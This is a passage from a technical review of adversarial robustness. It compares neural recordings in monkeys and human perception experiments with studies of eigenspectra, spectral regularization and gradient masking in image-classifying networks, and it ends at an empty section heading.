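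They could also shift the responses of several sites together. The average shift in the intended direction was 2.7 standard deviations, 2.6 times as large as the unintended effects on single images. So an attacker may be able to influence a group of neurons as well as a single one, though some combinations of responses were much easier to produce than others. The researchers thought the altered images looked almost the same as the originals. They suggest that many states of IT may correspond to the same percept, but they did not test what the monkeys saw. They also recorded only about ten sites at a time in an area with roughly 10 million neurons.

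### Is perception itself robust?

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested the other explanation, that perception is less robust than it seems. They showed people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose one of nine animal categories. Perturbations designed with ordinary networks barely affected people's answers. With perturbations of size 30 designed with an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbations targeted a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

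The sizes in these experiments differ greatly. The table converts each one into the typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value.

| Size of change (ε) | Typical change per pixel value | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | IT sites respond, but people detect the change at chance level |
| 4 | 1% | An IT site's least favourite category activates it as strongly as its favourite |
| 10 | 2.6% | IT sites fire more than for their favourite category |
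| 30 | 7.7% | About 90% of people's answers no longer match the original category |
| 130 | 34% | Typical distance between two unrelated photographs |

People's answers changed dramatically only at sizes well above those that disrupt single neurons. It is also debatable whether the answers at size 30 are errors. Guo and colleagues cite an argument by Tramèr and others that, above a size of about 20, an attacker can paste another object into the picture, and someone who then reports the new object has seen the image correctly. Gaziv and colleagues found that blending in a real image of the target category had no effect within the same limit, so the network's perturbations were far more efficient than blending. But they may still have worked by drawing an object of the target category into the picture.

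Disrupting human perception took a perturbation about twice as large as was needed to disrupt a comparable robust network equally. Human perception is therefore more robust than such a network on this test, but it is still vulnerable to small, well-chosen changes.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found that a large difference remains between how robust networks and people categorize images. They generated 1,008 images, on each of which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers tested matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), whereas the majority choice of other people matched them at least 85% of the time.

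The classifiers' average had to be 50%, because each choice agreed with only one member of a disagreeing pair. The experiment showed that none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the rest. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to generate the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

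*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares networks with recordings from macaque V4 and IT, based on the category decisions that their activity supports. Nine adversarially trained networks were no more similar to the monkeys than ordinary networks were, so a network can become robust without its representations becoming more like the brain's.

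### Building brain-like codes into networks

None of these experiments changed the eigenspectrum of a brain and then measured its robustness. Liu and colleagues followed a natural change in redundancy but did not test the code against attacks. Gaziv and colleagues shifted activity in chosen directions without altering the code that produced it. Even the effect of targeted perturbations on human brain areas is unknown. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) reports tests only on network models of the areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes.

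Other researchers have instead made networks more like brains. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues placed a simulated V1 before the usual layers of an image classifier. Dapello and others later trained networks to match activity in macaque IT, and reported better adversarial robustness and closer agreement with human behaviour. *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021) describes a network trained both to classify images and to predict recorded activity in macaque V1. This network was more robust to common image distortions that were absent from its training, but such distortions are a much weaker test than adversarial attacks. The improvement was smaller when electrical signals from the human scalp replaced neural recordings, as the title of *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial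 robustness by co-training object recognition models with human EEG* (2024) indicates.

Making a network match a brain changes many of the network's properties at once, including its preferred features, its sensitivity and perhaps its spectrum, so an improvement in robustness does not show which change caused it.

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that adding random noise to the units, similar to the variability of real neurons, makes both visual and auditory networks more robust to adversarial perturbations. Because of the noise, each input produces a cloud of responses instead of a single point, and the clouds for an original and its perturbed version overlap. More noise increases this overlap but also makes different inputs harder to distinguish, so the networks lose some accuracy on unaltered inputs. This trade-off arises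 from the size of the clouds rather than from the slope of the eigenspectrum.

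## Measurements of trained networks

Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network, show it as many images as they like and attack it using its exact derivatives. This lets them check directly whether networks with steeper eigenspectra are more resistant to attack. Most such studies measure trained networks without altering them, so they can show that two properties occur together but not that one causes the other.

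### Robust networks have slightly steeper spectra

Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) compared networks with macaque V1 in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*. They applied cvPCA to existing recordings of 166 V1 neurons in two macaques viewing natural scenes and obtained an eigenspectrum exponent slightly above 1. They caution that recordings of more neurons might change this value.

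Kong and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, image classifiers with 18 and 50 layers, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They ran 2,816 photographs through each network and fitted a power law to components 10 to 999 of each layer's responses. In both architectures, the adversarially trained version had higher exponents across the layers. The difference was small, and even the adversarially trained networks' exponents were well below 1.

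The direction of this difference fits the smoothness theory, but the theorem does not predict how much robustness a finite network gains from a slightly higher exponent.

To test whether the pattern holds more widely, Kong and colleagues studied 40 networks, 14 of them trained for robustness. They measured robust accuracy with very small attacks, such as changing each pixel by at most 1/1020 of its range, because larger attacks reduced most of the networks to chance accuracy. For each network, they used the exponent from the layer that best predicted the V1 recordings, then repeated the analysis using a different regression method to choose the layer.

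| Property compared with robust accuracy | Correlation, partial least squares | Correlation, ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting V1 responses | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Match to the level of detail V1 neurons prefer | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Power-law exponent | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The exponent accounts for about 13% of the variation in robust accuracy with the first method and less than 3% with the second, where the correlation could easily be due to chance. Between two versions of the same architecture, though, the robust one usually had the higher exponent. Adversarial training therefore seems to steepen a network's spectrum, but the spectrum poorly predicts which of two different architectures is more robust.

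Kong and colleagues suspected that ordinary networks have flat spectra because they respond to very fine detail. They showed each network 1,000 striped patches that varied in orientation, phase and fineness, and recorded which fineness each unit preferred. Many units preferred the finest stripes, whereas few V1 neurons do. They then scored how closely each network's distribution of preferences matched V1's, with 1 for an exact match. Adversarial training raised the score from 0.76 to 0.82 for ResNet-50 and from 0.77 to 0.79 for ResNet-18. Scores varied by about 0.04 between random samples of 150 units, which is more than the increase for ResNet-18.

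The steeper spectra may be a by-product of adversarial training. Kong and colleagues cite work by Yin and others in which adversarial training made networks less sensitive to fine-grained noise but more sensitive to coarser noise. If adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to fine detail, and fine detail is represented in the weaker components, the spectrum will steepen even if its slope does not itself affect robustness.

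Training the robust networks on perturbations of size 0.5, on the scale that Guo and colleagues used for monkeys, also improved their predictions of V1 responses. Training on larger perturbations did not improve the predictions further.

### More dimensions for higher visual areas and new categories

Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) found in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* that higher-dimensional networks better predict later visual areas, which is evidence against low-dimensional networks being better models of the brain in general. They studied 568 layers from 46 networks, mostly ResNets. The networks differed in their training tasks and images, and some were untrained. For each layer, they calculated the participation ratio from its responses to 10,000 photographs. They then used the layer's activity to predict responses at 168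 recording sites in macaque IT and tested the predictions on new images.

Layers with a higher participation ratio better predicted activity in inferior temporal cortex (IT). This was also true when Elmoznino and Bonner compared the same layer across differently trained networks of one architecture, so depth and the number of units cannot explain the relationship. They found a similar result for an area of human cortex that is important for recognizing objects.

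Macaque V1 did not show this relationship, so the finding does not directly contradict Kong and colleagues' finding. Elmoznino and Bonner point out that the V1 recordings used simple synthetic textures, which may not need many dimensions. They also suggest that the best number of dimensions may increase from early to later visual areas.

Their result does not show that IT itself is high-dimensional. A network that represents many properties of an image is more likely to represent the ones a given neuron responds to, and regression can select those and ignore the rest. In their simulations, high-dimensional models predicted brain activity better for this reason, and they expect the same advantage even if the brain's own code has few dimensions.

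In a second test, which did not involve the brain, Elmoznino and Bonner took 50 categories that none of the networks had seen in training. They averaged each network's responses to 50 images per category, then assigned each new image to the category with the nearest average. Networks with more effective dimensions made fewer mistakes.

The explanation is geometric. A network's response to an image differs from the average response for that image's category, and this difference causes an error only if it points towards another category. If the difference is equally likely to point in any direction in a D-dimensional space, its typical size along one particular direction is 1/√D of its length, which is half when D is 4 and a tenth when D is 100.

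As in the digit example of Goodfellow and colleagues, this square root protects against random perturbations but not adversarial ones. High dimensionality can therefore help a network learn new categories without making it more robust to adversarial perturbations, which Elmoznino and Bonner did not test.

### An exponent near 1 as a mark of quality

Some researchers have proposed using the exponent to measure how useful a representation is, which would be convenient because calculating a spectrum requires only unlabelled images. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea on three families of image classifiers. Two were convolutional networks (VGG and ResNet), which apply the same small filters at every position. The third was the vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and can combine information from all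 of them in every layer.

Ghosh and colleagues measured the exponent in many layers of networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear readout from each layer to classify objects in a different set of photographs. Most layers of the convolutional networks had exponents below 1, and most layers of the transformers had exponents above 1. Accuracy tended to be higher in layers with exponents closer to 1. The correlation between exponent and accuracy was −0.92 for exponents above 1 and 0.49 for those below.

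These correlations combine layers of different depths. The deepest layers had both the exponents nearest 1 and the best accuracy, as expected in networks trained to recognize objects, so depth could produce much of the correlation even if the exponent had no influence. When the task was to recognize indoor scenes, ordinary ResNets did not fit the pattern. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that those networks lacked relevant information, which would mean the exponent is informative only when a layer already represents what the task needs.

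They do explain why a very steep spectrum should make learning slow. A readout trained by gradient descent learns weak components more slowly than strong ones. They show that the time a linear readout needs to fit all N training examples grows roughly as N^α. With 1,000 examples, raising α from 1 to 2 could make training take about a thousand times longer. Their argument against flat spectra assumes infinite populations, and they acknowledge that it does not directly apply to finite ones.

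Ghosh and colleagues also describe exponents near 1 as a sign of robustness, but they mean robustness to wrong labels. They retrained the later layers of three ResNet-50 networks after giving 15% of the training images incorrect labels. Accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points in the network originally trained with labels, and by 3.2 and 3.4 points in the two originally trained without labels, which had exponents closer to 1. Three networks are too few to separate the effect of the exponent from that of the original training method, and the experiment did not test the networks on attacked images.

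### How many categories a readout can separate

Manifold capacity, the measure Chung and Abbott describe, reflects how the responses to different categories are arranged, which the eigenspectrum leaves out. For a network with N units, suppose we divide the categories into two groups at random and try to separate the groups with a weighted sum of the units and a threshold. Manifold capacity is the largest number of categories for which this usually works, divided by N.

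If every category produces only one response, the capacity is 2 categories per unit, so 1,000 units can separate about 2,000 categories. The responses to a real category fill a region, which lowers the capacity. In the theory behind the measure, a region's width is its radius multiplied by the square root of its dimension, so a region with radius 1 and 25 dimensions is as wide as one with radius 5 and a single dimension. Capacity also falls when the centres of the regions lie in similar directions.

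A network can have both high capacity and many effective dimensions if the centres of its regions spread out in many directions while each region stays small. It could then lose dimensions within the regions but keep all those that distinguish the regions from one another. A single exponent for the whole population cannot show which kind of dimension the network has lost.

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* applied the measure to an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained one, and two versions with noisy units in a simulated V1. The researchers used 50 images from each of 50 categories and attacked them with changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. In the last layer before classification, the attacks widened the category regions fastest in the ordinary network, less quickly in the noisy networks, and least in the adversarially trained network.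 They also aligned the regions' centres more closely, again with smaller changes in the more robust networks. Across networks and attack strengths, manifold capacity closely followed accuracy.

The team then tracked slightly altered copies of single images through the layers. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the spread of responses to each image's copies stayed about the same from layer to layer in the adversarially trained network but grew in the others. Adversarial training had therefore made the network less sensitive to small changes in each image. This sensitivity is a local property, like the Jacobian's singular values.

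In networks that recognize spoken words, training with noise had a similar effect. When the team switched the noise off after training, the geometry resembled that of an adversarially trained network, and the network was still more robust than one trained without noise. The overlap of noisy responses therefore accounts for only part of the robustness, because the noise also changes what the network learns.

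Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, trained networks toward a related geometric goal. The networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units and classified handwritten digits or small grey photographs. The team trained them one layer at a time to reach a chosen ratio of between-class to within-class distance, while keeping the classes readable. These networks resisted random noise and single-step attacks better than ordinary networks of the same shape.

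The spectra of both kinds of network followed a broken power law, as Pospisil and Pillow found in mouse V1. The weak components' variances fell more slowly in the ordinary networks, and Ren and colleagues say this explains why those networks are less robust. But their training method directly changed the distances between responses, which could have caused both the steeper tail and the robustness. Single-step attacks are also a weaker test than the repeated small steps that Mądry and colleagues used.

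### How much of a spectrum comes from the input

Because the variances of natural images already follow a power law, a network could show one without having learned anything. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, proved a version of this for a single layer with random weights. Their inputs follow a bell curve in every direction, with variances that fall as n^(−α) and α above 1. Each unit takes a random weighted sum of the inputs and applies a polynomial of degree p. For nearly all components of a sufficiently wide layer, the nth variance of the output is then proportional to

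(log^(p−1)(n + 1) / n)^α

The output has the same exponent as the input, apart from a logarithmic factor that disappears when p is 1. This factor grows slowly, but it can noticeably change a measured slope. When the input exponent was 1.31, Paquette and colleagues fitted components 11 to 200 of the output and obtained exponents between 1.06 and 1.17, although the true exponent was still 1.31.

They also measured how the spectrum of CIFAR-10 photographs changed across the layers of three networks. The images had an exponent of 1.35. After training, the exponent in the last layer was 1.40 in a 20-layer ResNet, 1.46 in a simpler convolutional network and 1.53 in a fully connected one. Random fully connected networks had flattened the spectrum from layer to layer, so training probably steepened it. But the differences between the final exponents and the input's were no larger than the change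 in slope that the logarithmic factor can produce in one layer.

Nakamuta and Teramae (2026), in *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, calculated what training adds. They analysed a very wide two-layer network without any nonlinearity, which learns to imitate a fixed target. The input's variances λₙ fall with exponent α, and the strengths μₙ with which the target depends on the same components fall with exponent β. The simplest case keeps the second layer fixed. The nth variance of the hidden layer after training time t is then

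λₙ·σ² + (λₙμₙ/c)·(1 − e^(−cλₙt))²

where σ² is the variance of the initial weights and c is a constant. The first term comes from the input and is there from the start, while learning produces the second. Early in training, the expression in brackets is about cλₙt, so the learned term is proportional to λₙ³μₙ and falls with exponent 3α + β. Once the network has learned a component, the bracket is close to 1 and the exponent is α + β. If both layers learn, the final exponent can instead be α + β/2.

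For α = β = 1, the exponent among the strong components would rise from 1 towards 4 and then settle near 2 or 1.5. Far enough along the spectrum, the learned term becomes smaller than the inherited one, so the weakest components always keep the input's exponent. In the lazy regime, where a network's hidden layers barely change during training, the whole spectrum keeps it. Simulations of nonlinear networks showed the same change from α to α + β.

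The model assumes that the target depends most on the directions in which the input varies most, which may not be true of a real task. Still, it shows that an exponent can change greatly for reasons unrelated to smoothness, because a linear network is perfectly smooth throughout training. It also suggests that the exponent may depend on when in training researchers measure it. Inheritance from the images cannot fully explain the brain's power law, since mouse V1 produced one even when the images were whitened.

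### Why exponents are hard to compare

The studies of image networks differ in what they measure and how they summarize it.

| Study | Activity measured | Summary of the spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | A layer's responses to 2,816 photographs | Slope over components 10 to 999 |
| Elmoznino and Bonner | Each filter's average response over the whole image, for 10,000 photographs | Participation ratio |
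| Ren and colleagues | Hidden layers of 1,000 units | One slope for strong components, another for weak ones |
| Paquette and colleagues | Every layer, for small photographs | Slope over components 11 to 200 |

These choices can change the result. Kong and colleagues' ResNets had spectra flatter than 1/n, and the robust ones were slightly closer to 1/n. Elmoznino and Bonner also studied many ResNets, but most of the spectra they measured were steeper than 1/n, with those of the best models closer to 1/n. One likely reason for the difference is that Elmoznino and Bonner averaged each filter's responses over all positions, which removes the variation across positions within an image. Without this averaging, they found a weaker relationship between a network's dimensionality and how well it predicted brain activity.

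As in the mouse recordings, using too few images makes a spectrum look steeper than it is. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions, each with a variance of exactly 1, so that α = 0. If the responses follow a bell curve, random-matrix theory predicts that the variances measured from 2,816 images will range from about 2.5 to 0.16. With 10,000 images, the range would still be about 1.7 to 0.47.

The participation ratio also depends on the width of the layer. The last layer has 512 filters in a ResNet-18 and 2,048 in a ResNet-50. If both had an exponent of exactly 1, their participation ratios would be about 28 and 41. Elmoznino and Bonner warn against comparing dimensionality across very different architectures, because an architecture's design can affect dimensionality regardless of learning. They suggest that this may be why another group, which compared a more varied set of networks, found no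 link between a network's dimensionality and how well it predicts responses in the visual cortex.

Kong and colleagues also found lower exponents when they showed the networks higher-resolution versions of the same pictures. To make the comparison with V1 fairer, they sampled 166 units from each network and used natural scenes from the monkey experiment. The networks' exponents were still lower than V1's, so the difference does not come only from the number of units or the choice of pictures.

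A single exponent is also not very informative if the spectrum does not follow a power law. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) conclude that how well a power law fits is more informative than whether its exponent is near 1. They studied 25 text models to find a way to choose the most useful layer without labelled data. Their score favours layers whose spectra fit a power law poorly, as measured by straightness on logarithmic axes. It also includes a measure of effective dimensions, the stability of the representation and a preference for fairly late layers.

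In 383 comparisons, the chosen layer performed 1.20 percentage points better than the final layer on average, while the best possible choice would have gained 3.00 points. Leaving out the quality of fit reduced the gain to 0.72 points, and leaving out effective dimensions reduced it to zero. But the published comparison does not include a version that uses the exponent in place of fit, so it does not show that fit is the better predictor. On tasks that required judging the similarity of two sentences, the best layers fitted a power law better than the final layer. Batra and colleagues measured performance on ordinary text and did not test adversarial robustness.

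A hidden layer's exponent does not determine how robust the network is, even if the exponent is measured perfectly. Suppose the next step in the network is a weighted sum of that layer's activity. Whitening the activity would change the exponent to 0, whatever its original value, and adjusting the weights could undo the whitening exactly. The network would then give the same output as before for every input, including adversarial ones, so its robust accuracy would not change.

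## Experiments that change the spectrum or limit sensitivity

To test whether the slope of a spectrum affects robustness, researchers have to change the slope and then attack the network. They usually change the slope with a regularizer, a penalty that training minimizes along with the network's errors. The penalty can apply to the variances of the activity, the singular values of the weight matrices or the Jacobian. Researchers call all three "spectral", but they are different quantities.

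A linear layer with two inputs shows the difference. Suppose the inputs have variances of 100 and 0.01, and the layer multiplies each by its own gain. The gains are the singular values of the layer's weight matrix. Because the layer is linear, this matrix is also its Jacobian, so the larger gain is the layer's greatest local sensitivity.

| Gains | Variances of the activity | Greatest sensitivity |
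|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 100 and 0.01 | 1 |
| 10 and 10 | 10,000 and 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 and 10 | 1 and 1 | 10 |

Raising both gains from 1 to 10 makes the layer ten times as sensitive but doesn't change the slope of its spectrum. Gains of 0.1 and 10 give the same sensitivity as two gains of 10, but make the spectrum flat. In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian also depends on how steeply each unit responds at the current input, so two networks with the same weights can differ in sensitivity if their units have different response curves.

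### Training toward a 1/n spectrum

Nassar and colleagues penalized activity variances. They wanted to know whether the spectrum found in mouse V1 would make an artificial network more robust. For each component from the tenth on, they set a target variance proportional to 1/n and scaled the targets to match the actual variance of the tenth component. If the tenth variance is 1, the target for the hundredth is 0.1 and for the thousandth 0.01. The penalty for a component whose actual variance is r times its target is

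(r − 1)² + max(0, r − 1)

The squared term penalizes variances that are too large or too small. The other term further penalizes those that are too large, because a spectrum that falls too slowly makes an infinite code rough. A variance 50% above its target gets a penalty of 0.75, and one 50% below gets 0.25. Nassar and colleagues left the first nine components free because the mouse spectrum followed a power law only from about the tenth. The penalty depends only on the shape of the spectrum, so it does not directly limit sensitivity.

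To calculate the variances exactly, Nassar and colleagues would have had to find the principal components again for every batch of training images, and the time this takes grows as the cube of the number of units. They instead found the components once per pass through the training set and measured the variance of each batch's activity along those directions. This approximation works only if the network changes slowly, so they used a low learning rate. Each batch also had to contain more images than the widest layer had units. With 2,000 units and 3,000 images per batch, a pass through the 60,000 MNIST digits takes 20 batches, so they had to find the components only once per pass instead of 20 times.

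Their simplest network had one hidden layer of 2,000 units. They attacked it with the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues and with a 40-step attack. The penalty brought the spectrum close to 1/n and made the network significantly more robust to both attacks, even though it had not been trained on adversarial images. It was still far less robust than the best networks of the time. The penalized network also needed many more components to account for 90% of its variance, so its effective dimensionality increased along with its robustness.

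### What happens in the middle layers

The smoothness theorem concerns only a network's input and its final representation, so Nassar and colleagues tested whether the layers in between matter. They whitened the activity of the second layer throughout training in a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, which made the network much easier to fool. Adding the 1/n penalty to the third layer gave that layer's spectrum a 1/n tail but did not restore robustness.

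Since the next layer's weights can undo whitening, the damage probably came from what the network learned while its activity was whitened. Whitening multiplies a component with a variance of 0.0001 by 100, which makes it as easy for later layers to use as the strongest component. The network may then have learned to rely on faint details that a small change to the image can alter.

Without whitening, a 1/n penalty on the last hidden layer alone made a small convolutional network more robust, but not the fully connected network. Penalizing every hidden layer made both more robust, though the spectra of the earlier layers moved only part of the way towards 1/n. For the convolutional network, penalizing every layer worked about as well as penalizing only the last.

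Nassar and colleagues also trained networks with what they call Jacobian regularization, which penalizes the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This gradient combines the Jacobian with the effect of each output on the loss. This penalty made the networks more robust to adversarial attacks than the 1/n penalty did, but their spectra did not follow 1/n. In the fully connected network, a 1/n spectrum in the last hidden layer was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness.

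With random noise, the gap between the two penalties narrowed. The ranking reversed for the convolutional networks, which did better with the 1/n penalty than with the gradient penalty.

### Trying other exponents

Gerum, Pirlot and colleagues (2022), in *Different Spectral Representations in Optimized Artificial Neural Networks and Brains*, tried a range of target exponents in networks similar to those of Nassar and colleagues, who had tried only one. They estimated the spectrum's exponent by fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes, and penalized its difference from the target with a strength β of 0.1 or 1. They chose each attack's size to roughly halve accuracy, so the sizes differ between networks.

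| Network and images | Best exponent for accuracy on unaltered images | Best exponent for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, MNIST | About 3 | Higher exponents were better |
| Three hidden layers, MNIST | About 2.4 | About 2 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | Lower exponents were better | No clear peak |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Below 1 | About 3 |

The CIFAR-10 network gives the most direct experimental evidence for the trade-off between effective dimensions and robustness. It was most accurate on ordinary photographs with a flat spectrum and most resistant to attack with a steep one. In the fully connected networks, by contrast, accuracy and robustness were both highest at fairly high exponents. With one hidden layer, networks trained with the stronger penalty were never more accurate on unaltered images than the unpenalized network, and those trained with the weaker penalty were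 more accurate only at exponents above about 1.5.

Gerum and colleagues suggest that these optimal exponents are higher than the brain's because the networks had only one narrow task. Nine dimensions are enough to arrange ten kinds of digit so that a readout can separate them. A brain handles many kinds of images and tasks, so it may benefit from more dimensions. If this explanation is right, the best exponent should fall as a network learns more tasks, but the team did not test this.

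Ghosh and colleagues found that the most accurate layers had exponents near 1. Networks that learn a task well may end up near that value even if forcing the exponent to 1 does not improve them.

### Two penalties with opposite effects

Nassar and colleagues increased the effective dimension of a network and made it more robust, while Gerum and colleagues made similar networks more robust by reducing their effective dimension. Both studies used MNIST digits and a hidden layer of 2,000 units, so their opposite results need an explanation.

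The choice of comparisons may explain part of this. Nassar and colleagues compared an exponent of 1 only with no penalty, so we don't know whether 2 or 3 would have worked even better. Gerum and colleagues found that their stronger penalty generally produced more robust networks than the weaker one, so the exponent is probably not the only thing that matters. Penalizing a spectrum may help in a way that doesn't depend on the target exponent.

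The two teams also measured dimensionality differently. If the first component holds 91% of the variance, the number of components needed to reach 90% is one, however slowly the rest of the spectrum falls. Making the strong components more equal raises that number even if the tail becomes steeper. Reporting both this count and the tail exponent for the same networks would show whether the teams moved the spectrum in opposite directions.

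Training time and network design may also have affected the results. Gerum and colleagues trained their simplest network for 50 passes in batches of 2,500, or about 1,200 updates, and it classified only 93% to 95% of the digits correctly. Since exponents can change during training, some of the differences may reflect how far training had progressed. Nassar and colleagues used a different activation function in their simplest network and rescaled its activity with batch normalization, which strengthened the effect of their penalty.

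Ren and colleagues found steeper tails in their more robust networks, which fits Gerum's results, though the training method itself may explain both. The broken power law also changed when the team destroyed the spatial structure of the images while keeping the same statistics, so the shape of the spectrum depended on the arrangement of the pixels as well as on the training method.

### Smaller gradients as a common cause

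The 1/n penalty and the gradient penalty might both work by making the network less sensitive, whatever they do to its dimensions. To see what the 1/n penalty had changed, Nassar and colleagues calculated how each pixel affected the variances of the last hidden layer. In the fully connected network, both penalties produced smoother patterns that covered more of the image. Two networks with different spectra can therefore respond to similar features.

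In large networks, small gradients and robustness go closely together. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of three image classifiers. They added up the absolute gradients of the loss across all pixels, and the average total was 53 to 104 times smaller in the adversarially trained versions.

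A network can also have small gradients without being robust. When a classifier is almost certain of its answer, its loss is close to zero, and slightly altering the image barely changes it. A gradient-based attack then has almost no gradient to follow, even if another small change to the image would fool the network. Researchers call this gradient masking.

A ten-step attack on a ResNet-50, one of the ordinary networks in the comparison, failed on 0.25% of the images. The average gradient for those images was 0.03, compared with 3,021 for the images on which the attack succeeded. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, some of which don't need gradients, reduced the network's accuracy to zero, so the network was not robust even on the images where the weaker attack had failed.

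Nassar's and Gerum's experiments may have the same error. The usual multi-step attack moves each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. In both papers' formulas, each of the 40 steps instead moves the pixel by 0.01 times the gradient itself. If a pixel's gradient stays at 0.01, the pixel moves only 0.004 in total, even when the limit is 0.05. The single-step attack uses the sign and moves the pixel the full 0.05. If the teams' programs followed the published formulas, any penalty that shrinks gradients would also weaken the 40-step attack.

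One of Gerum's results is consistent with this concern. In the convolutional network trained on digits, the stronger penalty clearly helped against the 40-step attack but not against the single-step one, although a multi-step attack should normally be harder to resist.

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) recounts that many early defences turned out to rely on gradient masking, and that AutoAttack became a standard test in response. Measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack used. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 51.31% accuracy against a 50-step attack but 42.43% against AutoAttack. Another network, trained only on single-step attacks, classified 84.89% of unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones.

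Neither Nassar nor Gerum used AutoAttack. The single-step results suggest that gradient masking in the 40-step attack cannot explain all of the robustness, but a single step is a weak test. Both teams published their code, so other researchers could rerun the experiments with AutoAttack and measure the gradients. Until someone does, we don't know how much of the robustness is real, and the two results cannot settle whether a network needs more dimensions or fewer.

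### From sensitivity to a minimum distance

The link between the Jacobian and robustness is more direct. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, derive a minimum size for any change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. They split the classifier into hidden layers, which turn an image x into features Φ(x), and a linear readout, which gives each class a score.

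Suppose the correct class c leads another class k by a margin m. The margin is the dot product of the features with w, the difference between the two classes' readout weights. (If the readout has constant terms, m includes their difference.) An attacker has to reduce m to zero. The derivation has three steps:

1. Let S be the greatest sensitivity of the features anywhere within a distance R of the image. A change of size δ, no larger than R, then moves the features by at most Sδ.
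2. Moving the features by that amount changes the margin by at most ‖w‖Sδ, where ‖w‖ is the length of w.
3. To change the answer from c to k, the attacker needs ‖w‖Sδ to be at least m, so δ must be at least m / (‖w‖S).

If the margin is 3, the length of w is 2 and S is 5, the attacker needs a change of at least 0.3. Halving S to 2.5, with the margin and w unchanged, doubles this minimum to 0.6. Repeating the calculation for every wrong class and taking the smallest result gives a lower bound on the change needed to reach any of them. The guarantee holds only up to a distance R, because S may be larger beyond it.

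Yang and colleagues designed their penalty to reduce the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the Jacobian. That eigenvalue is the square of the local sensitivity, so their bound implies that reducing it encourages robustness, although they write in one remark that increasing it does.

The bound has no term for the eigenspectrum of the activity or the number of dimensions. Robustness depends on how far apart the network places different classes relative to how quickly its features can change, so low sensitivity alone is not enough. Dividing all the features by ten divides S by ten but also divides the margin by ten, so the minimum distance stays the same.

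### Penalizing the hidden weights

Finding S exactly would require searching every image within the distance R, which is too slow during training, so Yang and colleagues started from an upper limit that is easier to calculate. If no unit's response curve has a slope greater than 1, the sensitivity of the hidden layers cannot exceed the product of the largest singular values of their weight matrices. The team penalized the sum of the squares of these values because a sum is easier to optimize than a product.

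The product of the layers' largest singular values can greatly overestimate a network's sensitivity. If one layer multiplies direction A by 10 and direction B by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, each layer has a largest singular value of 10, and the product is 100. Together, however, the layers multiply both directions by 1. A penalty on the weights would push both layers to change even though the combined network is not very sensitive.

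Earlier penalties also covered the readout. Yang and colleagues recount that in 2017 Hein and Andriushchenko derived a similar bound for the whole network, and Yoshida and Miyato penalized the largest singular value of every layer. Yang and colleagues left out the readout because users often discard it and train a new one for another task. In a small test network, penalizing every layer mainly shrank the readout and failed to control the hidden layer. Their penalty shrank the hidden weights, but the readout weights grew.

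That growth could cancel the benefit. In a network with ReLU units and no constant terms, halving the hidden weights and doubling the readout weights leaves every output unchanged, including those for adversarial images. The penalty can help only if it also changes the relative strengths of different features, which the team's experiments suggest it does.

They measured the average size of the smallest change that fooled each network:

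- On MNIST, a network with one hidden layer became more robust but slightly less accurate. It lost less accuracy and gained more robustness than a network with a penalty on every layer. When the team trained a new readout on the same hidden features, the loss of accuracy disappeared.
- A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 became both more accurate and more robust. Most of the gain came from images that had been very easy to attack. Penalizing every layer worked about as well.
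- When the ResNet-18 instead learned features without labels, the penalty slightly improved accuracy and robustness.
- A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then adapted to CIFAR-10 reached about 96% accuracy with or without the penalty. Using the penalty during the original training made it considerably more robust, but using it during adaptation usually made it less robust.

Reducing sensitivity therefore does not always reduce accuracy. However, the attack in these experiments uses only the network's answers to search for a nearby image that changes them. This avoids misleading gradients, but the attack may miss the closest such image and so overestimate the distance to it. Yang and colleagues did not compare their penalty with adversarial training or report robust accuracy against AutoAttack.

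### Guarantees without losing dimensions

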